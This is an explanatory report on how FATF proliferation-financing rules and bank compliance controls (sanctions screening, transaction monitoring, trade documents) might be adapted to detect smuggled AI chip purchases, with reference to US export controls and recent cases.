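# FATF proliferation-financing standards as a model for monitoring prohibited purchases of AI chips and computing power

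## What is proliferation financing, and what does it have to do with AI chips?

Proliferation financing means providing money or financial services for making, acquiring or moving nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and their delivery systems. Most states that want such weapons cannot make every part at home, so they buy abroad, often through companies that hide who the buyer is. Banks process the payments, and since the 2000s governments have asked them to help find these buyers. AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, are also controlled goods, and part of the same reasoning could extend to them.

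A case from Florida shows how a hidden purchase works. In November 2025, US prosecutors announced charges over a company called Janford Realtor, which they say ordered advanced AI chips although it had no legitimate role in the chip industry. Nearly $4 million arrived by wire transfer from China. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, an article by the US law firm Morrison Foerster, outlines the indictment. According to the indictment, fake contracts made it look as if customers in Malaysia and Thailand would receive the chips, and the defendants used intermediaries to hide that the chips were going to China.

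If the allegations are true, Janford was a front company, a firm that buys or pays in its own name to hide the real buyer. If it had bought centrifuge parts for a nuclear weapons programme, the payments would have been proliferation financing. The payments didn't count as proliferation financing because they were for chips, even though the order, the transfer and the detour through a third country could have looked much the same to a bank.

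### The FATF and its terms

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets and reviews the global rules against money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing. The G7 governments founded it in 1989. It writes recommendations, governments turn them into national law, and national authorities enforce that law. The FATF does not supervise banks itself. Its reach is close to worldwide. In the round of reviews that it tallied in April 2025, the FATF and its regional sister bodies had assessed 194 members.

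The FATF uses "proliferation financing" in a broad sense and a narrow one, and the gap between them matters a good deal for chips. The broad sense appears as a working definition in the FATF's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025). It covers raising, moving or making available funds or other assets for the purposes of weapons proliferation, including the purchase of goods with civilian uses for illegitimate ends. The narrow sense governs what the FATF obliges countries to assess. There, proliferation financing *risk* means only the risk that someone breaches, evades or fails to apply targeted financial sanctions, which are orders to freeze the assets of named persons or entities and to deny them funds. The names come from the United Nations Security Council. When the FATF published its report in June 2025, the narrow sense covered North Korea alone, because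 the corresponding measures against Iran's nuclear programme had lapsed in October 2023. (The Security Council's sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025.)

The FATF acknowledges that no universal definition exists, and it recommended adding an official one to its glossary within five years. Under the narrow definition, a bank mainly checks whether its customers and payees are on a list of names or act for someone who is. Under the broad definition, somebody has to find out what the goods are and who will use them, which is much harder to do from inside a bank. The comparison with AI chips relies almost entirely on the broad definition.

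Export controls underlie the financial rules. These laws require a government licence to send certain goods or technology to certain places, users or uses. Many of the controlled items are dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses. For example, the same precise pressure gauge can serve a semiconductor factory or a uranium enrichment plant. The licensing officer therefore needs to know the end user, meaning the party that will actually use the goods, and not only the buyer or shipper named on the papers. Barred buyers respond by hiding behind a procurement network, which is the set of companies, brokers and shippers through which they obtain controlled goods.

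Banks help detect proliferation financing mainly by filing suspicious activity reports (FATF texts also call them suspicious transaction reports). A bank that finds a transaction suspicious files a confidential report with its country's financial intelligence unit, the government office that analyses such reports. In the United States, that office is the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. The unit can combine reports from several banks and pass its findings to police or customs investigators. The FATF says authorities rely on these reports to start investigations of proliferation financing and sanctions evasion, so it urges governments and banks to share more information with each other.

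### Three financial crimes, one set of bank controls

Banks built most of their controls to catch money laundering, which hides the fact that money came from a crime. A drug dealer, for example, needs to make cash from past sales look legitimate. Investigators look for signs of this, such as cash deposits that do not fit the customer's business or transfers through a string of accounts with no commercial purpose.

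In terrorist financing, by contrast, the money may come from wages or honest donations, and the crime lies in what it will pay for. The sums are often small, so a payment that funds terrorism may look like rent or a family remittance. Lists of known persons and police intelligence help identify such payments, but the size of a transfer usually does not.

In proliferation financing, the money and the goods may both be legal. For example, a state can use its ordinary budget to buy a machine tool from a manufacturer that sells such tools every week. The invoice is for a real machine at about the right price. The deal is illegal because of who will use the machine and because nobody obtained the required licence. A bank that checks only the source of the funds or only the goods would find nothing wrong.

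Real cases are often more complicated than this, partly because a weapons programme has to raise money as well as spend it. Some of that money comes from crime. North Korea stole $1.5 billion from the virtual-asset company ByBit in February 2025, and someone then has to launder such proceeds. Money can also come from what looks like ordinary trade. The FATF reports that wigs and false eyelashes made up nearly 60 per cent of North Korea's exports to one neighbouring country through the first half of 2024. UN sanctions do not forbid companies to buy them, but the trading companies that produce the wigs answer to entities on the UN sanctions list, and firms further down the supply chain may not know this.

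Procurement networks also use money launderers' methods when they spend. In its summary of the same report, the FATF (2025) lists four main methods of evasion, which are using intermediaries, obscuring who owns a company, using virtual assets and other new technologies, and exploiting shipping. At least the first three are also familiar from money laundering. A bank's existing checks on customers and owners therefore work fairly well against a hidden buyer, because they can expose a front company whatever it buys, but its checks on the source of funds work badly.

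For AI chips, only the spending side of proliferation financing matters. A large technology company can afford a few thousand processors, so the source of its money needs no explanation. It is hard to discover that the company is paying when the invoice names a small trading firm.

### Why AI chips invite the comparison

AI chips resemble the goods in proliferation cases in several ways that a bank might notice. They are expensive, and buyers want them in bulk, usually already mounted in servers. One network that US authorities broke up in December 2025 had allegedly exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth, a sum that would be hard to move in cash. The chips are also under export control, so some sales are illegal, and they commonly pass through resellers and freight companies on their way to a data centre, which makes it easier for a barred buyer to stay hidden.

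Few people now seriously dispute that AI chips are being smuggled. Nvidia, the American company that designs many of the most capable AI chips, has a commercial reason to play the smuggling down, yet its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) also reports his position that Nvidia itself had complied with the export controls. By the beginning of that month, US prosecutors had brought at least five cases over alleged smuggling routes to China, against a total of 14 defendants, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

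The comparison has limits. North Korea's weapons programme has no lawful customers, but most customers for AI chips are lawful, including some in China, so a large payment for chips is weak evidence of a prohibited purchase. Chips can also be used from another continent, unlike a centrifuge, which has to be where its owner wants the uranium. A company that cannot buy chips may be able to rent compute, the computing power that chips supply, from a cloud provider abroad. The payment is then for a service, and no controlled goods cross the border to the company that uses them.

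### What the United States restricts in late 2026

The main controls on AI chips are American. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has revised the terms repeatedly.

Until January 2026 BIS presumed that it would refuse a licence for the most capable chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips below two ceilings. One ceiling concerns total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly

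TPP = peak speed (trillions of operations per second) × bits per operation

and has to stay under 21,000. The other concerns memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip exchanges data with its memory, which has to stay under 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 15,800, and its memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second. It passes both tests. Nvidia's later B200, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000, fails both.

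Passing only makes an application eligible for review. The exporter must certify, among other things, that American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers receive. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export. The Chinese recipient must run "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures", which check who its users are, to prevent barred parties from using the chips remotely. KYC is a banking term, so BIS has already borrowed one piece of financial regulation, though it has put the duty on the owner of the hardware rather than on the bank that handles the payment.

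The presumption of refusal still applies to chips above the ceilings. It also applies to re-exports to China from other countries, and to sales to companies outside China whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. BIS emphasised this last point in guidance of 31 May 2026. An exporter needs a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company wherever that company is located (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). The legality of a sale in Singapore can therefore depend on who owns the buyer, which banks already have to check when they take on a corporate customer.

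A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its two main additions. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. They also need a licence to send them anywhere in the world if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP of compute, roughly the output of 760 H200s.

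Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the five countries were singled out because the Commerce Secretary judged that they carried a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. The fake contracts in the Florida case named customers in two of these countries, Malaysia and Thailand. A smuggler who tried the same thing today would need to deceive a licensing officer as well as a seller.

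The legal trade, meanwhile, has stalled. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to the Reuters story *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Ya Libnan, 2026). A bank trying to learn what an illegal chip payment looks like would have had to revise its picture several times in 2026.

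No international agreement yet bans anyone from buying AI chips. US law covers many chips made abroad with US technology, but it is still only one country's law. The FATF's duty to freeze assets rests on Security Council resolutions, and the Council keeps no list of forbidden chip buyers. A similar duty for chips would therefore have to be based on national export controls or a new agreement.

Whether such a counterpart is worth building depends on whether the FATF system finds hidden buyers of weapons goods or mostly produces paperwork about them, and on whether similar duties would find hidden buyers of chips. A poor record with weapons goods would not settle whether the duties would work for chips, because a chip purchase can be many times larger than an order for a few machine parts, but also far easier to mistake for ordinary business.

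## What do the FATF standards require of countries and banks?

Only a few of the FATF's forty Recommendations deal with proliferation financing. Recommendation 7 requires countries to freeze the assets of listed proliferators. Recommendation 1 requires countries, banks and some other businesses to assess the risk that the freeze fails. Recommendation 15 extends these duties to crypto firms, and Recommendation 2 requires government agencies to cooperate. Recommendation 7 matters most, because the required risk assessments are about whether its sanctions could fail.

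### Freezing, denying and reporting

Recommendation 7 requires countries to freeze "without delay" the assets of everyone on the Security Council's lists of people and organisations involved in weapons programmes. Countries must also make sure that no funds or other assets reach them "directly or indirectly". An interpretive note sets out how. CFATF, the FATF's Caribbean sister body, has an early version of both texts on its page *Recommendation 7*. The FATF revised the note in June 2017 to match newer UN resolutions (FATF 2012, log of changes), but the main duties are the same.

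The FATF's glossary defines "without delay" as, ideally, within hours of a designation, which is when the Security Council or one of its sanctions committees adds a name to the list. A company that learns of its listing before its bank does can empty the account, so the bank needs to act quickly and the account holder gets no warning of the freeze.

The duty to freeze applies to every person and company in the country, so a machine-tool maker that holds a listed customer's deposit must freeze it too. Only banks and certain other businesses must also tell the authorities what they have frozen and which transactions they have stopped, including attempted ones. Governments must check that these businesses comply and must be able to punish them if they don't.

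A freeze covers more than bank balances. In North Korea's case, it includes ships, according to the FATF's *Guidance on Counter Proliferation Financing* (2018). It also covers assets abroad that belong to bodies of the North Korean government or ruling party, if the country concerned determines that they are connected with the nuclear or missile programmes.

Recommendation 7 can catch front companies because of the word "indirectly". The freeze applies to anyone acting on behalf of a listed party or at its direction, and to any company that a listed party owns or controls, even if they are not listed themselves. A bank can check a name against a list in less than a second, but that check won't show whether an unlisted company takes orders from a listed one.

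The lists grow only when governments propose names, and governments are not obliged to do so. In June 2025 the FATF noted that no name had been added to the UN's North Korea list in almost a decade. The panel of UN experts that investigated evasion of these sanctions lost its mandate in 2024. Many countries had used its reports in their own risk assessments. A front company set up in the last few years is therefore probably missing from the list, and a bank that only checks customers' names against the list will let its payments through.

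Countries also need a way to release frozen money. A listed person must be able to ask the UN to remove their name from the list, and someone who has the same name as a listed person must be able to get their account unfrozen promptly. Countries can give listed persons access to frozen funds for purposes that the UN resolutions allow, such as food, rent and medical treatment. They can also allow interest to be added to a frozen account, as long as the interest is frozen too.

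A further exception, under Resolution 1737 on Iran, allows a listed party to pay a debt from a contract it signed before it was listed. The governments involved must first determine that the contract is unrelated to prohibited goods or services and that no listed party will receive the payment, and they must notify the UN sanctions committee ten working days in advance. This is one of the few places in Recommendation 7 where anyone has to examine the goods, and the duty falls on governments, not banks.

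### The duty to assess risk

Recommendation 7 is rule-based. The freeze applies in full to every customer, and a bank cannot skip it because it considers its business low-risk. The FATF's money-laundering rules, by contrast, mostly let a bank put more effort where it sees more risk. In 2018 the FATF noted that its standards still did not require countries to assess their proliferation-financing risks.

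Since the FATF revised Recommendation 1 in October 2020, countries and banks have had to identify and assess proliferation-financing risks and take action to reduce them. The same duty applies to "designated non-financial businesses and professions", which include casinos, estate agents, dealers in precious metals and stones, lawyers, accountants and firms that set up companies for others. In June 2021 the FATF clarified that it also applies to crypto firms. Machine-tool makers, freight companies, sellers of AI chips and cloud providers are not covered. They have to obey asset freezes, but the FATF does not require them to assess proliferation-financing risks.

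Under the FATF's *Guidance on Proliferation Financing Risk Assessment and Mitigation* (2021), a bank should assess how its customers, the countries it deals with, its products and the ways it delivers them expose it to proliferation-financing risk. It should record the results, keep them up to date and be ready to give them to the authorities. It may do this within its existing compliance programme. The FATF suggests that countries consider factors such as close links with listed parties, their output of dual-use goods and loopholes in their sanctions laws.

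Some of the risk comes from ordinary failures, such as a ministry passing on a new listing late, a bank setting up its screening software badly, or staff not being trained. The rest comes from listed parties who deliberately evade the freeze through shell companies, joint ventures, dummy accounts and middlemen. To counter evasion, the FATF recommends stronger customer due diligence, which means a bank's checks on who its customer is, who owns it and what business it does. The bank should identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, because the name on the account may belong to a stand-in.

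The effort required depends on the risk. A small bank with mostly local, low-risk customers may rely on public records and what customers report about themselves. A country may exempt a whole type of business from the assessment if it has proved that the risk is low, although the freeze still applies. The FATF also warns banks against closing the accounts of whole classes of customers as a precaution, because those customers may turn to providers with weaker controls or none. In February 2025, the FATF revised Recommendation 1 again to put more weight on proportionate measures.

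The 2020 change did not change the rules for suspicious activity reports. Recommendation 20 requires a bank to file one if it suspects that funds are the proceeds of crime or are related to terrorist financing, but it does not mention proliferation financing. The FATF stated in 2021 that the new duties do not expand the older ones in Recommendations 9 to 23. The omission is odd because authorities depend on these reports to start investigations of proliferation financing. Countries can close the gap in their own laws. The United States, for example, asks its banks to report suspected evasion of export controls.

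Many countries have done little with the new duty. Nearly half of those that answered a questionnaire for FATF's 2025 study had not checked whether they were vulnerable to proliferation financing, and six more concluded that they were not. Some countries that rated their vulnerability as low cited their distance from sanctioned states or lack of trade with them. These reasons are sensible but incomplete. Procurement networks use intermediaries in third countries because nobody there expects them.

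### Two definitions that only partly overlap

Countries and banks must assess proliferation-financing risk, which the FATF in 2021 limited "strictly and only" to neglect or evasion of the sanctions in Recommendation 7. The broader working definition of proliferation financing covers financing for a weapons purpose, from development and manufacture to brokering, transport and use, even if no one involved is on a sanctions list.

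The narrow and broad definitions each cover cases that the other does not. If a state under no UN sanctions secretly buys parts for a chemical weapon, the payment is proliferation financing in the broad sense, but Recommendation 7 does not cover it because no listed party is involved. If a listed North Korean company buys carpets for its office, the payment breaches the freeze and so meets the narrow definition, but it falls outside the broad one because the carpets do not help build a weapon.

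A 2010 version of the broad definition also required the financing to be "in contravention of national laws or, where applicable, international obligations". The current working definition drops this condition. It gave banks and prosecutors a firmer test, since they could check whether a particular law, such as an export control, forbade the deal. Without it, they have to establish that the purpose was proliferation, which the buyer will have tried hard to hide.

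Many FATF members use a broader definition of proliferation financing than the standards require. When the FATF collected cases for its 2025 study, many countries named Iran and Russia as current threats, though neither was then under UN proliferation sanctions. The FATF included those cases but said that doing so created no new obligations.

The FATF proposed to adopt an official definition of proliferation financing by mid-2030 because, it said, differences between countries undermine international cooperation. If one country investigates a payment as proliferation financing but another considers it an ordinary sale, the second country may have no legal ground for handing over bank records. An official definition could help, but it would not by itself give banks more to do, because Recommendation 1 would still limit banks' risk assessments to the sanctions in Recommendation 7 unless the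 FATF also rewrote Recommendation 1.

### Names, activities and goods

Recommendation 7 is list-based, so a bank's duty to freeze depends on a link to a name. The Security Council also forbids certain activities whoever carries them out. Its resolutions on North Korea and Iran contain bans of this kind on financial services for prohibited weapons work, and the bans bind all UN members. The FATF nevertheless keeps them outside Recommendation 7 and does not assess them in its reviews. It still discussed them in its FATF guidance of 2018, on the ground that targeted financial sanctions "alone cannot address the financing of illicit procurement by the DPRK and Iran". (DPRK is North Korea's official abbreviation.)

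Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, is broader still because it does not single out any country or company. Under it, every state must forbid non-state actors to finance proliferation, and must control the funds and services used to export and trans-ship items that would contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The resolution defines a non-state actor as anyone acting without a state's lawful authority, so the term can cover a private broker as well as a terrorist group. But neither Recommendation 7 nor the FATF's measure of how well countries apply it covers Resolution 1540. The resolution enters the FATF standards mainly through Recommendation 2, on cooperation between agencies.

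Export controls, which start from the goods rather than a list of names, come from national law, and the FATF's Recommendations contain no list of controlled goods for banks to check. Recommendation 2 does ask licensing offices and customs to cooperate with financial supervisors and intelligence agencies. In its 2021 guidance, for example, the FATF suggests that authorities share records of export licences they refused because of suspected links to listed parties. Such sharing could work well where agencies do it. A licensing office knows who tried and failed to get a controlled machine, and a financial intelligence unit may know that the same people have since paid for one through another company, while a bank usually has neither piece of information.

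American controls on AI chips are also based on the goods being sold, and most of the companies that need a licence are not on any sanctions list. If a government applied Recommendation 7 to chips unchanged, banks would have to stop only buyers already on a sanctions list, along with their agents and subsidiaries. A rule covering other buyers would have to resemble the activity-based bans, which the FATF has never tested in its reviews.

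### How Iran dropped out of Recommendation 7 and came back

Recommendation 7 follows the Security Council's decisions, so its scope can change without any action by the FATF, as it did with Iran. The Council first imposed asset freezes over Iran's nuclear programme in Resolution 1737 of 2006, after Iran refused to stop enriching uranium, and added more names in later resolutions. In 2015, in Resolution 2231, it endorsed a deal under which Iran limited its programme in return for sanctions relief. Many names came off the list in January 2016, and by February 2018 it contained 23 people and 61 organisations.

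Those last listings lapsed in October 2023. A bank that followed only the UN lists could then deal with an Iranian company whose assets it had been required to freeze a month earlier, even if the company's business was the same. Several countries kept freezes in place under their own sanctions laws, so little changed in practice for many banks.

The nuclear deal contained a procedure, known as snapback, for restoring the UN sanctions. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started it on 28 August 2025. According to the law firm Covington's *Reimposition of UN-Mandated Sanctions Against Iran and Additional EU and UK Sanctions* (2025), their notice began a 30-day period after which the sanctions returned automatically, without the approval of Russia, China or any other Council member. Only a new resolution to continue the sanctions relief could have prevented this, and the Council did not adopt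 one.

The restoration took effect at 8 pm New York time on 27 September 2025. It brought back six resolutions as they had applied before the deal, so more names returned than had lapsed in 2023. The United Kingdom reapplied 121 designations, according to a government statement carried by Wired-Gov (2025), compared with the 84 on the UN list in early 2018. The European Union reimposed its suspended sanctions on Monday 29 September, more than a day after the UN measures returned, although the date had been known for a month. On 16 October, Finland's Financial Supervisory Authority urged the firms it supervises to take the freezes into account (FIN-FSA, *Sanctions against Iran reimposed*, 2025). The firms may have been legally required to act sooner, but the "within a matter of hours" standard is clearly hard to meet, even for governments that want to.

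The FATF treats the restored sanctions as fully in force. In its *Update Re application of UN Security Council Resolutions related to Iran* of 29 October 2025, it confirmed that Recommendation 7 covers the six resolutions and that its reviews of countries assess whether they apply them. The standards needed only minor updates to their references. The FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2025) had already reminded all countries of their duty to address proliferation-financing risks from Iran. The FATF repeated the reminder in February, June and October 2026, according to FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026).

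Iran, Russia and China dispute the restoration. In a joint letter to the UN on 18 October 2025, they argued that the European notice had no legal force and that Resolution 2231 had expired that day, together with its restrictions on Iran. China is a member of the FATF, while Russia's membership has been suspended since February 2023. The FATF's position is hard to reconcile with the three governments' argument, and a country that accepted the argument and did not freeze the assets of the restored names would probably get a worse rating for Recommendation 7. Its banks would also have to decide whether to send payments that are legal at home but might involve a party whose assets the receiving bank abroad must freeze.

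The FATF has also called for countermeasures against Iran since February 2020, under Recommendation 19. These respond to weaknesses in Iran's own rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, and they concern dealings with the country as a whole, so they stayed in place while the UN listings were gone. In October 2025, the FATF's examples were keeping Iranian banks from opening branches abroad and foreign banks from opening them in Iran. By June 2026, the examples in the FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2026) also covered crypto firms, a ban on new correspondent relationships (the accounts that banks hold with each other to make payments across borders), and risk-based limits on transactions with people in Iran. A bank could therefore have good reason to be careful with an Iranian payment in 2024 even if there was no listed person or company whose assets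 it had to freeze.

### An example: machine parts for a listed buyer

Suppose a listed North Korean entity wants precision parts for a machine tool. It cannot buy them itself, so it asks a small trading company in another country to order them from a European manufacturer for $150,000. The trading company is not listed and has an account at a local bank.

When the company opened the account, the bank had to establish who the customer was, who owned it and what business it intended to do, and to check the names against the UN list. Nothing matched, because the owner named on the papers had no record. The bank also had to consider whether customers of this type, in this country, raised its risk, and to check them more closely if they did. It did not have to refuse the company just because procurement networks often use trading companies.

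Then the company orders the payment. The bank must make sure it is not sending money to or for a listed party, so in practice it screens the names of the payer and the payee again. It finds no match, because the manufacturer is a respectable firm. Recommendation 7 does not require the bank to find out what the parts can do, whether they need an export licence or where they will end up. Unless something else concerns the bank, the payment goes through, even though it is the kind that Recommendation 7 is supposed to prevent. Whether a regulator could punish the bank afterwards depends on national law and on how good the bank's checks were.

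Suppose instead that a bank employee notices that the company has previously traded only in frozen fish. This is not enough for a freeze, because unusual business does not show that the company acts for a listed party. If the bank's own risk assessment treats the customer as high-risk, the bank should look further, for instance by asking for the contract and the end user's name. It does not have to prove who the end user is. The FATF standards clearly require a suspicious activity report only if the bank also suspects that proceeds of crime are involved or that there is a link to terrorism, but national law may require one in other cases.

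The company sends the contract and mistakenly includes a letter in which the listed entity gives it instructions and promises to repay the $150,000. Because the company is acting on behalf of a listed party, the bank must immediately stop the payment and freeze everything it holds for the company, not only the price of the parts. The bank must do this without warning the company first, and it must report the frozen funds and the attempted payment to the authorities. It does not have to wait for the UN to list the trading company. The freeze applies whatever the company is buying, so the bank does not have to show that the parts have anything to do with weapons.

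The company may object that the letter is a forgery. The country must have a procedure for examining the claim and releasing the money if the bank was wrong. It must also protect third parties who acted in good faith, such as the manufacturer. The government may propose that the Security Council list the trading company, which would warn banks in other countries, but it does not have to.

If the buyer behind the trading company had been a weapons laboratory with no connection to a listed party, Recommendation 7 would not have required a freeze even after the letter arrived. The bank might still have had to refuse the payment under an activity-based UN ban or a national law. Similarly, an AI company that secretly buys chips through a trading firm is normally neither on a UN list nor connected to a listed party, so Recommendation 7 would not require a freeze even if the bank had the company's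 full confession on file.

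## What can a bank see of a forbidden purchase?

A bank that handles a payment for forbidden goods can normally see who is paying whom and how much, but rarely what the money is for or who will use the goods. How much more it can find out depends on its place in the chain of banks, and on whether the buyer and seller want a bank to guarantee the sale or only to move the money.

### One payment, three banks

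In the earlier example, a trading company secretly orders $150,000 of precision parts for a listed North Korean buyer. The company has an account at a local bank, and the European manufacturer has an account at another. If the price is in dollars and the two banks hold no accounts with each other, they need an intermediary bank, typically a large one in New York where both have dollar accounts.

The company gives its bank the manufacturer's name and account number, the amount and a short reference, such as "invoice 4471". The bank checks that the company has the money, screens the names and sends a message to the intermediary bank. The intermediary bank screens the names again, moves $150,000 from the account of the company's bank to the account of the manufacturer's bank, and passes the message on. The manufacturer's bank then credits the manufacturer's account.

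All three banks therefore see much the same message. It contains the names and account numbers of the payer and the payee, usually the payer's address, the banks involved, the date, the currency and the amount. It also has a free-text reference, traditionally up to 140 characters, where the payer can write almost anything or nothing. The current international message format, ISO 20022, has an optional field for the "ultimate debtor", the party on whose behalf the payer is paying, but a front company would leave it empty. There is no standard field for the end user or for the export-control classification, the code used to determine whether a product needs an export licence.

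What the banks know beyond the message differs:

| | Trading company's bank | Intermediary bank | Manufacturer's bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, accounts, amount, reference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owner of the trading company | The owner named on the papers | Usually not | Usually not |
| Trading company's other payments | Those through its account there | Those that happen to pass through | Those to the bank's own customers |
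| The goods | Only if it asks | Only if it asks the other banks | A rough idea, from knowing the manufacturer |
| Export-control classification | Not normally | Not normally | Not normally |
| End user | Not normally | Not normally | Not normally |

The trading company's bank is in the best position to notice something odd about the buyer. When a bank takes on a customer that trades internationally, it should learn who the customer's main business partners are, where they are, what goods they exchange and how much trade to expect in a year. This advice comes from the Wolfsberg Group, ICC and BAFT's *Trade Finance Principles* (2019). (The Wolfsberg Group is an association of large international banks, the ICC is the International Chamber of Commerce, and BAFT is an industry body for trade finance.)

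The intermediary bank knows less because, as the FATF points out, it often has no relationship with the other banks' customers. But it handles payments from many banks, so it may be the only one that can notice five companies in three countries paying the same small supplier. The manufacturer's bank knows that its customer makes precision parts, but not which ones this invoice covers. The manufacturer should know how export law classifies the parts, and the trading company knows who will use them, but neither has to tell a bank.

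The hidden buyer also has to get money to the trading company. Suppose $160,000 arrives in the company's account from an unrelated firm, and $150,000 leaves for the manufacturer three days later. The company's bank can see that the company does little except pass money along. But the FATF reports that procurement networks often route payments through several banks in several countries. The hidden buyer's money may go to an account at a different bank, and then no single bank sees both payments.

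### Open account and letters of credit

In this example the parties trade on open account, meaning they agree the terms between themselves and banks only move the money. The Wolfsberg Group, ICC and BAFT call this transfer a "clean payment". Unless the bank is also lending money for the deal, it generally does not know the reason for the payment. It can do little more than run its usual money-laundering and sanctions checks on the payment message.

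A letter of credit gives banks much more to look at. It is a bank's promise to pay the seller once the seller hands over certain documents, and it suits companies that do not yet trust each other. The trading company would ask its bank to issue one to the manufacturer. The manufacturer would then ship the parts and give its own bank the invoice and the transport papers, such as a bill of lading, which is the carrier's receipt for the cargo. Before paying, the banks would compare these papers with the terms of the letter. The usual international rules give each bank up to five banking days to do this.

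The banks would now have a description of the goods, their quantity and price, the route, and the name of the consignee (the party due to receive the cargo). They could check whether the ship made the voyage, or check a container number with the International Maritime Bureau, part of the International Chamber of Commerce.

Banks check documents but do not inspect the goods, so a false invoice can pass if it agrees with a false bill of lading. Prices are also a weak check, because specialised parts have no public market price and the bank does not know what discounts the parties agreed. The Wolfsberg Group, ICC and BAFT expect bank staff to spot obvious dual-use goods, but think exporters, customs and licensing agencies are better able to identify the rest.

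A case from the United Arab Emirates in the FATF report shows what a bank can and cannot learn from trade documents. In 2021 a company in a free zone applied for permits to export inverters worth about $25,000. The bill of lading and bill of sale gave conflicting information about the seller and the country of origin, and investigators later found that the supposed seller mainly traded in nuts. The country's nuclear regulator spotted the problem, but a bank with both documents could also have noticed the conflict. The authorities relied on a technical report from the regulator to confirm that the inverters were dual-use goods, and a bank would not have had that report.

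Banks get such papers for only a small part of world trade. The most direct figure for open-account trade dates from 2009, when The Global Treasurer's *Open Account Trading* put it at 80 per cent of cross-border trade, or about $12.6 trillion. It attributed the figure to SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other payment messages. The figure covers all trade without a letter of credit, so it presumably includes some sales that buyers paid for in advance.

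Figures for letters of credit support the same conclusion. Schmidt-Eisenlohr, in *trade finance*, also uses SWIFT data and puts them at 13 per cent of world trade in 2011. The ICC (2025) estimated that its register covered 17 per cent of the world's documentary trade, which includes letters of credit, in 2024. The register held $490 billion, which implies a world total of about $2.9 trillion, or 12 per cent of that year's $23.8 trillion in exports.

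Banks can see more than the payment in some open-account trade, because they lend against the invoices and can ask to see them. The same ICC estimates imply that banks financed about $6.5 trillion of open-account trade in 2024, or about 27 per cent of exports. For most of the remaining trade, roughly three-fifths of the world total, a bank probably sees only the payment. The estimates are rough, but even large errors would not change this conclusion much.

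A buyer with something to hide can choose to pay on open account. The FATF treats open-account payment as a warning sign when the deal involves a country known for trans-shipment. But if most trade is on open account and much of it passes through such countries, a very large number of ordinary sales also fit that description.

### Matching names against lists

Banks have two main ways of finding a forbidden payment. The simpler one is name screening, in which software compares the names in a payment with sanctions lists before the bank sends the money.

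A bank's screening software has to look for similar names as well as exact matches, because a Korean surname may appear as Ri, Lee, Yi or Rhee, companies abbreviate their names, and listed people use aliases. The software scores how similar two names are and raises an alert if the score is above a threshold. If the bank lowers the threshold, it catches more misspelled names but also flags more innocent people with similar names.

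When a name in a payment matches one on a sanctions list, bank staff try to work out whether both names refer to the same person or company. They may compare dates of birth, passport numbers and known aliases, but a payment message often contains none of these, so they have to ask the customer or another bank. Some countries told the FATF that false matches were a problem. Company registers and other public records can help resolve them.

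Name screening produces false alarms, but whether a payee is a listed company has a definite answer. Screening misses front companies that nobody has listed, however, and a network can keep creating them. US prosecutors allege that people working for North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank, which is on the UN list, moved at least $2.5 billion through more than 250 front companies. According to the indictment, which the FATF summarises, they set up new companies when their business partners grew suspicious of the old ones.

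A bank can also screen against other lists, such as the US Entity List of foreign parties that need a licence to receive certain American goods. The list includes some addresses as well as names, so screening can catch a new company that has moved into an old one's office. The Institute for Financial Integrity's *Navigating the Convergence of Sanctions Evasion, Export Control Evasion, and Money Laundering* (2025) recommends adding the list to banks' screening software, but warns that a match there means less than a match on a sanctions list. The deal may be legal, depending on the goods, their use, the end user and whether the exporter has a licence, and the bank cannot learn all of this from the payment.

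### Watching for unusual behaviour

Banks use transaction monitoring software to find payments that do not fit the customer. The software may apply fixed rules, such as flagging a company whose monthly payments abroad suddenly grow fivefold, or use a statistical model to compare the company with similar ones. Banks usually run these checks after the payment has gone through, so monitoring is better at exposing a network than at stopping its first purchase.

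The great advantage of transaction monitoring is that it can find a front company that is not on any sanctions list. Compliance staff seem to value this. When the FATF consulted the private sector on good practices for detecting sanctions evasion, 67 per cent of respondents mentioned transaction monitoring and 50 per cent mentioned sanctions screening. These figures show which methods firms favour but don't measure how many evaders either method finds.

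Alerts for unusual activity can also flag honest companies, which often enter new markets, change suppliers, or place one large order after a year of small ones. An analyst who looks into an alert may get a plausible explanation from the customer and have no way to test it.

Firms in several sectors told the FATF that authorities give them too little feedback on their suspicious activity reports. If a bank never hears which of its reports were useful, it cannot tell whether its monitoring rules work and has little basis for changing them.

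### Four ways to hide a buyer

Each of the four main evasion methods in the FATF's 2025 report removes something that a bank would need to see.

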